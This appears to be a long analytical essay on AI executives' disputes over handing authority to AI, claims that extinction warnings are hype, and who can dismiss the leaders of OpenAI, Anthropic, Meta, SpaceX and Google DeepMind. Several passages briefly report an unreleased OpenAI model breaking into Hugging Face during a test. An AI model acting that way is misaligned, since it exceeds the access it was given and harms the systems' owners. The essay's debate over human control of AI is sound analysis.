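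On November 25 Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. They reasoned that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing its decisions would be irrational or even unethical, just as it would be wrong to insist on human drivers once self-driving cars were safer. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

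The article listed several of Amodei's remarks. In February he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first, and that AI systems might one day run research projects and give orders to human scientists. But Mills included his statement that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Anthropic replied in the article that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

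Alexandr Wang of Meta had written on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither man named Anthropic. At a New York Times conference, Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea."

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his post on X, in which he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He complained that Mills had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by the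 report, saying that it "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

Amodei denied the headline's claim about free will, but the article itself mostly alleged that people at Anthropic would give up *some* decisions. His February remark gives some support to that narrower claim. The claim about Anthropic's employees is weaker because it comes from unnamed people and does not indicate how many employees hold the view.

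Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well for a car, less well for a weapon that chooses whom to kill, and not at all for the possible future economy that Barak objected to, in which AI systems would distribute resources. Also, if AI drafts the laws, advises the judges and sets the interest rate, it is completing separate tasks that together make up most of what a government does. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then keep the legal right to take decisions back without knowing when to use it.

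Amodei countered that unnamed rivals were engaged in "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", repeating phrases about human control without changing what they build. He has a point, because OpenAI and Meta also want to automate ever more complex work, and Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less than their rhetoric implies. Anthropic's statements deserve the same scrutiny. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by Anthropic's other leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one, but this is an informed guess at best, because Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing about the subject.

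OpenAI's statement of November 30 sets out two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each new level of ability. Downes calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That may be too harsh, since a limit that moves can still stop a company that has not met its conditions. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want the AI laboratories to agree on the limits. If the laboratories did so alone, the same few executives would decide how much smarter than people a machine may be.

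## The view that talk of superintelligence serves its makers

Some critics think AI executives are promoting their products when they tell governments that they might lose control of what they are building. These critics argue that a chief executive who says his product could end the world makes himself look uniquely important, attracts money, and draws attention away from harm his company is already doing.

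People who make this charge can mean different things by it. Some think the leaders don't believe their own warnings. Others think the leaders do believe them and profit from them anyway. Still others think the talk misleads the public, whatever the leaders believe. Proof that Altman or Amodei is sincere would answer only the first of these criticisms.

Some people who make this accusation are optimistic about AI. In *The death of humanity*, Stephen Messer (2026) promises "the most magical age in human history" and writes that everyone who promotes the extinction story has something to sell.

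### "The good guys"

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, says the warnings about AI carry a "coded message" that it will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if the public makes the mistake of not letting them. This is an unkind but recognizable summary of the case for careful developers. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, an interview by Duran (2026), she connected the message to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and the defense contracts they wanted. She added that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to go public. Anthropic went public later that month. Her account is also hard to test, because it uses the same motive to explain both selling shares and refusing to sell them.

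A month earlier, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she had accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

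Amodei wants a law requiring tests that Anthropic already runs, which gives her view some support. But a warning about extinction does not protect a company from ordinary law. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that California has sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. FLI's pause letter combined its warnings with a call for liability. Whether a warning leads to capture depends on what the person giving it asks for.

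### Do the leaders believe it?

In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), describes quasi-religious movements around the ideas that AGI could solve all of humanity's problems or kill everyone. Even after interviewing people at every level of OpenAI, she finds it really hard to tell whether Altman believes these ideas or has just found them politically useful.

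Altman's public statements about the danger have changed over time. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a worldwide success, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. By September 2026 he was warning the Security Council about losing control. A cynic can explain each change by self-interest, since fear helped to recruit idealists in 2015 and would have invited regulators in 2024. But he might have said the same things if he had changed his mind as the technology changed. Given the complaints about his honesty, his word alone can't settle which explanation is right.

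If fear sold AI, other executives should have used it too, but most played down the danger. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered, "more hysterical." Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. By early 2025, Musk was the only head of a technology giant who had said explicitly that AI might end humanity. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

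This is good evidence against a plot by the whole industry, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because their founders, unlike Huang, presented themselves from the start as safer developers of a dangerous technology.

The leaders' private statements are better evidence of whether they believed their own warnings. Gebru herself recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the real existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. Musk's e-mails about DeepMind and the founders' 2017 quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship" show the same fears, and those messages became public only through a lawsuit years later. People rarely keep up a marketing line while fighting each other over who will be chief executive. The messages show ambition as well as fear, so they don't prove that anyone's motives were pure, but they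 make it hard to believe that the fear was invented for customers.

People with no AI company to sell also give these warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio made his career at a university. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the panic of September 2026 began with the resignation of a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, adds that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. That is a fair complaint about the news coverage, but Hinton is a senior researcher, and he told the BBC that month that a risk above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". He may be wrong, and other eminent researchers think he is, but a sales motive doesn't explain his warning.

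The evangelical writer Russell Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, asks why no one cares that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control. His title separates disliking the executives from disbelieving them, which the surveys of distrust tend to run together. Disliking Altman is a reason to check his claims by examining the models and consulting researchers who don't work for him, but not a reason to assume the reverse of whatever he says. X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also suggest that the stakes are lopsided. They allow that the leaders' reasons for backing a slowdown may be self-serving, but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

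### A profitable belief

Ball argues, without calling the leaders liars, that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose technologies most people can't understand, and did it so well that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". By its logic, AI must be dangerous because only a special genius could have made it.

Executives can benefit from talking about superintelligence even when they sincerely believe what they say. Altman's warnings had helped him to recruit for OpenAI, and the investment firm Foundation Capital gives a frank account of a later case in *Narrative power in the AI era*. Once human-level performance no longer seemed ambitious enough, the companies had a "narrative problem", which they solved by talking about superintelligence. Meta invested about $15 billion in Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, in June 2025 to hire him for its superintelligence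 lab. The label helped Meta to justify its enormous spending, and it appealed to top researchers far more than a job improving advertisements would have.

But the label advertised power, and Zuckerberg raised and spent that money without warning anyone that Meta might destroy the world. A warning also advertises power indirectly, since nobody fears a feeble product, but it has drawbacks that a boast lacks. Gardels (2026) gives one in the title of *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Cal Newport describes AI executives pushing back in 2026 against claims about mass job losses, and reads their softer tone as "PR damage control". If he is right, they had decided that frightening people hurt their business.

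Share prices don't clearly show whether the warnings help the companies. AI shares fell in September, during the warnings. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November, although the company had listed the dangers of its technology in its filing. But a first-day jump mostly shows that the offer price was low, not whether investors liked the warnings, ignored them or bought in spite of them.

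The leaders probably gain something from believing that their work is the most important in the world. This gives outsiders reason to be careful, particularly about the step from "this technology is dangerous" to "therefore we should be the ones to build it". Hinton and Bengio support the first claim, but the second has far less support among people who don't stand to benefit.

### The harm already here

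In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) writes that "we could waste a lot of time speculating" about what tech billionaires believe. She focuses instead on the effect of their talk of extinction, which she considers a convenient distraction from harms that people already know about. She also finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

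Hao supplies much of the detail for this complaint. Altman has said he wants 250 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2033 for OpenAI alone, about 45 times what New York City uses on average, and Hao expects most of the power to come from fossil fuels. In Kenya she met workers whom OpenAI had contracted to help build a filter for its models. They had to read some of the worst material on the internet, along with similar material generated by OpenAI's models, and suffered lasting psychological harm. She calls the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea" and objects to using a speculative future to excuse damage that is happening now. Her objection applies at least as much to promises of utopia as to warnings of doom.

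All of this can be true without the warnings being a distraction. AI leaders have talked publicly about extinction since at least 2023, and the opposition that Lennard describes grew over the same years. Coxon's resignation is also a simpler explanation for the timing in September. Some protesters see no conflict between the two concerns. Gardels's essay includes a photograph of demonstrators who marched through London past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. They were protesting against the environmental and social costs of data centers, and they wanted a pause in AI development until laws provided safety measures and democratic control.

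Lawmakers' time is limited, however, so hearings about superintelligence leave less time for hearings about Kenyan contractors. Bode thinks the press's obsession with doomsday also hides a more basic problem, which is that America's public interest regulators no longer function. If he is right, people who fear extinction have as much reason to be alarmed as he does, because any limit on superintelligence would need a working regulator to enforce it.

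### "Normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, but they do not accuse anyone of bad faith. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they place AI alongside electricity and the internet as a technology that may transform society but that people can and should control. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide whether to adopt them, and the wider economy slowly reorganizes around them. Each stage can move only so fast, so they expect the largest effects to take decades.

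They also think that drastic measures against it could backfire. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, its main harms will resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A law that confined AI to a few licensed companies would presumably make inequality worse. They would rather governments build resilience, the ability to cope with unforeseen shocks.

Some readers took "normal" to mean harmless. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that they had never meant "nothing to see here", and pointed to chatbot companions and "AI psychosis" as effects that had surprised most observers. They repeated their central claim that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". In their view, people therefore have many chances to step in and less need to worry about how fast the models improve.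 They expect this to hold even if AI improves itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this claim because OpenAI had not released the model that did it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving a model tools during a test is already a kind of deployment, and that better security at Hugging Face is the sort of outside limit they have in mind. That would rescue the principle, but if deployment can happen inside a laboratory, the company's managers get the first chance to step in and the public can act only afterward. Slow adoption also delays benefits more than attacks, since a hospital may take ten years to change how it works, but an agent can break into its computers without anyone adopting it.

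Not all critics of the AI industry accept the label "normal technology" either. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in schools, rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

### After the results of 2026

When Hao called AGI a matter of faith, she cited a 2025 survey in which roughly three-quarters of long-standing AI researchers outside industry did not think the field was on a path to it. Since then, AI systems have produced the mathematical results that struck Christiano, and Claude has come to write most of its own code. In November, OpenAI found a major security flaw in Java, a widely used programming language, and Oracle issued a patch. AI systems still make mistakes that would embarrass a careful employee, so Gebru is sometimes right to call them "faulty" and "unreliable", but they can also do things that few people can.

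The results make it much harder to dismiss superintelligence as a marketing term, though they don't show that it is near or that it would kill anyone. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that anyone who says AI cannot do some human task must now explain why. He thinks companies can automate almost anything by paying enough people to record themselves doing it and training a model on the recordings. He concludes this too quickly, because a recording shows how people work, not how to surpass them, but the mathematical results suggest that models can sometimes go beyond their examples. *ai is not normal technology* (2026) turns the suspicion of convenient beliefs on the skeptics, arguing that the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

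Their point about adoption has held up better than their doubts about superintelligence. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, told a conference of historians in November that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", as he writes in How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor gives the example of radiologists, who are still in demand although AI can read many scans. An executive's claim that a new model will remake the economy by next year therefore deserves doubt, even if the model is as capable as he says.

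Hao's complaint about vocabulary also holds. Without an agreed test for AGI or superintelligence, a company can announce that it has reached either one, or is about to, whenever that is useful. The complaint about expertise holds too. Someone can know how to build a model without knowing how a court, a school or an army will use it, yet, as Ball complains, reporters treated Anthropic's researchers as the people who surely know best.

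The harshest criticism takes the leaders at their word. Current Affairs, in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why "ruthless private companies" have such power over the future. A chief executive can answer the charge of hype by showing that he means what he says, but the more convincing he is, the harder it is to justify letting him decide whether to continue.

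## Can a company's own rules restrain its leader?

A company's board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive who lies or takes too much risk. People who want careful developers to lead rely on this, since even a careful leader may become less careful. People who want a particular leader replaced also rely on it, because someone must be able to replace him. Those who think that no small group should control superintelligence, or that nobody should build it yet, doubt that a few directors can stand up to a chief executive whom investors and staff want to keep. Among the frontier companies, only OpenAI's board has tried to dismiss its chief executive.

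### Five days in November 2023

In 2019 OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit business to raise money for computing power, and put it under the board of the original nonprofit. Investors could earn only a limited return. The directors had to put OpenAI's mission, to make AGI benefit all of humanity, ahead of the company's success or even its survival. They could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and neither investors nor staff had a say.

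By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Two of them, Altman and Greg Brockman, ran the company. The others were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. These four had lost confidence in Altman, partly because of Sutskever's memos, and they had enough votes to remove him.

On Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, says Altman responded by asking how he could help. On legal advice, the directors told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They made Mira Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned that day.

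Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and learned of Altman's dismissal moments before it happened. "I couldn't get anything out of anybody," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said later. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Within hours Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested it would proceed only if Altman came back. Altman flew home to San Francisco, where lawyers, investors and a public relations adviser helped him plan his return.

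Over the weekend investors pressed the directors to reinstate Altman, and the two sides negotiated. On Sunday he visited OpenAI's offices wearing a guest badge. The talks failed, and that night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group, along with any colleagues who wanted to join them.

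In a letter that appeared on Monday, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati's complaints had helped bring about the dismissal, but according to 中国企业家杂志 she was the first to sign. Sutskever, who had delivered the news to Altman three days earlier, signed too. Colleagues called some people who hesitated and pleaded with them to sign.

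Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard.

No court had overturned the dismissal, and nobody seriously claimed that the directors lacked the power to dismiss Altman. They gave way because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. Toner saw two options, undoing the decision or letting the company fall apart. Sutskever later testified that he had believed OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. The directors' duty to the mission would have allowed them to accept the company's destruction, but the researchers would then have continued the same work at Microsoft, without a charity's board overseeing them.

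In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that threatening to resign would have less effect as OpenAI came closer to AGI. In 2023 the staff used that threat to protect the chief executive, and it was strong enough to reverse the board's decision to fire him.

The directors also made mistakes. They gave their largest investor no time to prepare and told the staff almost nothing, so employees had to weigh a vague accusation against the likely loss of their money and their boss. If the board had published two or three documented examples of what it meant by "candid", it might have kept more of the staff on its side. Another board might be able to dismiss a popular chief executive, but the episode shows that the votes of four directors are not enough if the staff can leave together, a richer company will take them in, and investors can withhold money.

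### A review without a report

The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation of their allegations, overseen by an independent board. The new directors were not clearly independent of Altman. During the crisis he had texted Nadella to suggest a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive, "and then bret handles the investigation". Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out.

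WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. Its lawyers briefed the directors orally and produced no written report, but OpenAI published a short summary. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the main finding that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

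Taylor and Summers defended the review as thorough and independent, and said they had concluded unanimously that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. They may be right, but the published findings do not show whether Altman misled the board, because he could have done so without the board being obliged to fire him.

Companies often keep such reviews private to protect witnesses and avoid lawsuits, but a charity has less excuse for doing so. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". A report with the witnesses' names removed would have let some of those beneficiaries judge for themselves.

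### Who can remove Altman now

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later restructuring to the failed dismissal. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control and make it a minority shareholder that would fund projects in health, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, objected. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring on October 28.

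The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of it. In return for not objecting, the California Attorney General (2025) and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, obtained several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through special shares called Class N.
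- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore investors' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and it can halt a release even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chairman may not sit on the company's board, and within a year one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
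- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

The company's board can dismiss Altman as chief executive. If it refuses, the Foundation can replace the directors who refused. The Foundation has 11 directors, so six votes should be enough. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, points out that nine of the 11, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Only Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, the committee's chairman, do not. If both wanted Altman gone, they would still have to persuade four members of the company's board to overrule that board's decision.

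The California agreement gives the OpenAI Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, but not the sole power to remove them. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original plan, explains that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation as having the sole power to do both.

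The other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director at present. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, about nine-tenths of all the other shares would have to vote for it. But the Foundation may sell its stake. It would still control the board through its Class N shares, as Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, but it would lose the votes that now protect its directors from the other shareholders. Investors today have at least a remote chance of removing a director who angers them, whereas in 2023 those who wanted Altman back could only apply pressure.

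The directors' loyalties are a bigger problem than the voting rules. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain fears could bias its safety committee toward speed. In July 2026 two bank chiefs joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They may be excellent directors, but OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen people who would delay its stock market launch.

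Some directors also have financial interests in OpenAI's business partners. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and Taylor runs a software company that is an OpenAI partner. Such interests are common in Silicon Valley and are not misconduct if directors declare them and stay out of the relevant votes, but they make it harder to call the board independent. The California agreement requires a majority of independent directors but lets the company's board decide which directors count as independent.

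The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks its directors' attempt to do so in November 2023. "Illusory" would better describe the nonprofit's control after that attempt, since the directors who made it are gone.

Still, the conditions improve on what OpenAI first proposed. In 2023 only the charity's own directors and, in theory, the attorneys general could enforce its duties. California's attorney general now has written terms to enforce in court, senior executives must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and he can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review major changes. But the Foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares, and with them control of the company. California would get 21 days'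 notice and would have to go to court to stop them.

### Two promises

OpenAI has also made promises about its conduct, and two of them would have been expensive to keep.

Amodei put a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter that the company would stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead. Typically, this would apply once the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

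OpenAI has never stopped competing with anyone on these grounds. It went on competing with Anthropic, which is run by the man behind the promise, even after Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". That does not prove a breach, because OpenAI can answer that Anthropic is not ahead, not aligned with OpenAI's values, or not close enough to AGI. The charter lets OpenAI judge all three, so the promise restrains it very little.

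The attorneys general made OpenAI's new company adopt the charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. The certificate does not include it. OpenAI also dropped a clearer commitment, which had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's license. Under the new structure, the nonprofit has no special right over AGI, and Microsoft's license no longer excludes it.

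In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

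Former staff say the team got between 1% and 2%, which OpenAI disputes. Part of the disagreement may come from the wording. Spread evenly over four years, 20% of a fixed amount is 5% a year. If the company's total had tripled, that 5% would be less than 2% of the new total. OpenAI could then have been on schedule even though the team got almost none of the added computing power. But most people who heard "20%" in 2023 would have expected far more, and Leike, who knew what the team needed, did not think it was getting enough. OpenAI could settle the disagreement by publishing how much computing power the team used each month.

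No one outside management could enforce either promise. The team could complain, and its leaders could leave, which they did. The safety committee's power to halt a release is stronger because it belongs to named people who can use it without Altman's agreement.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Amodei and his colleagues had seen OpenAI's arrangements from inside, and they chose a different design when they founded Anthropic. Their company is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity owns it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they don't gain from a higher share price the way most directors do.

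The trust has five seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the four people who held seats in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. All four are distinguished, but none made a career in AI alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

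For its stock market launch, Anthropic created a single Class F share to protect its founders' control. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and leaves public investors with 49.9%. A company owned by seven of the founders holds it. The founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth does not weaken this control, since Lichtenberg calculates that they could part with 98% of their shares and keep the vote.

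If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share follows the public shareholders' votes. The share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so it would remain even if Amodei and three others left. After it ends, public shareholders will elect the three directors, while the trust keeps its four. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover of the board.

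Removing Amodei as chief executive would take a majority of Anthropic's board. In October, his side of the board consisted of himself, his sister Daniela, who chairs it, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty.

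With all four of the trust's board seats filled, its directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei, but with one seat empty the vote could split three to three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the rules in force before the listing. A court might not let Amodei cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, and Anthropic may have changed the rule since. Even so, the vacancy could prevent the trust's directors from dismissing him, and trustees who take their power seriously should fill it quickly.

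Suppose instead that the trust's directors sided with Amodei and the trustees wanted to replace them. The trustees could freely replace three of the four. The fourth is a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), if the trust chooses someone for this seat or removes its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. If the employees voted to keep the designated director, that director and the three elected by shareholders would form a majority. This is presumably why Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

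Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on Anthropic's nominating committee, where she helps decide whether the independent trust may choose its fourth director. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, which would exclude her, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls its board.

It makes sense to give employees a role, because they know the company better than four part-time trustees do and might resist if somebody took control of the trust. But OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive in 2023, when his dismissal threatened the value of their shares, and Anthropic's staff also own shares. In a dispute about a dangerous but very profitable model, employees would have the same conflict of interest as investors.

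Amodei could lose his job as chief executive and stay on the board. The trust could not remove him as a director, because he holds one of the seats that shareholders fill. Four of the seven founders could, and he and his sister are presumably two of the seven.

Outsiders cannot check some of the most important rules because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. loops can only presume that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The trustees choose their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found nothing in the company's filing that clearly requires management to ask the board before releasing a dangerous model. The trustees might learn of a release after it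 had happened, and their main remedy, replacing directors, would be much too slow to stop one.

### Leaders whom nobody can outvote

The rules at Meta and SpaceX do little to restrain their leaders. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but has more than half of the votes, so he can elect the directors who would have to dismiss him. Elon Musk can do the same at SpaceX. Other shareholders can complain, sell their shares, or sue if either man breaks the law.

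Investors have had little financial reason to resist multiple share classes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed slightly.

Founder control also has a safety advantage. If Zuckerberg became convinced that superintelligence was too dangerous, he could stop Meta's work on it immediately, and no shareholder could replace him for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Anthropic has long argued that its safety mission needs this kind of protection. But supervoting shares protect a founder's bad decisions as well as his good ones, so they are a reasonable choice only for people who already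 trust the founder.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could dismiss him as he could any other senior manager. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never named the members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold a little over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

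| Leader | Who can dismiss him | Who chooses those people | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | The company's board | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders can choose three | The staff may decide who fills one of the trust's four seats |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | The company's board | Zuckerberg | He has more than half of the votes |
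| Musk (SpaceX) | The company's board | Musk | He has 84% of the votes |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Pichai | Alphabet's board appoints Pichai | None in the rules |

On paper, Hassabis is the easiest of the five to remove, followed by Amodei and Altman. But the people above Hassabis run a business, and they could dismiss him for being too slow as easily as for being reckless. Nothing in Alphabet's structure requires them to prefer safety. Of the five companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic have rules that give power to people with a stated duty to the public.

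### What would show that a rule binds

A rule restrains a leader if it makes him do something he would not otherwise have done. Amodei announced the delay of Anthropic's next training run as his own decision, so it is evidence about his judgment, and perhaps his sincerity, but not about the trust's power over him. Similarly, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are little evidence of its safety committee's power unless the committee imposed them against management's wishes.

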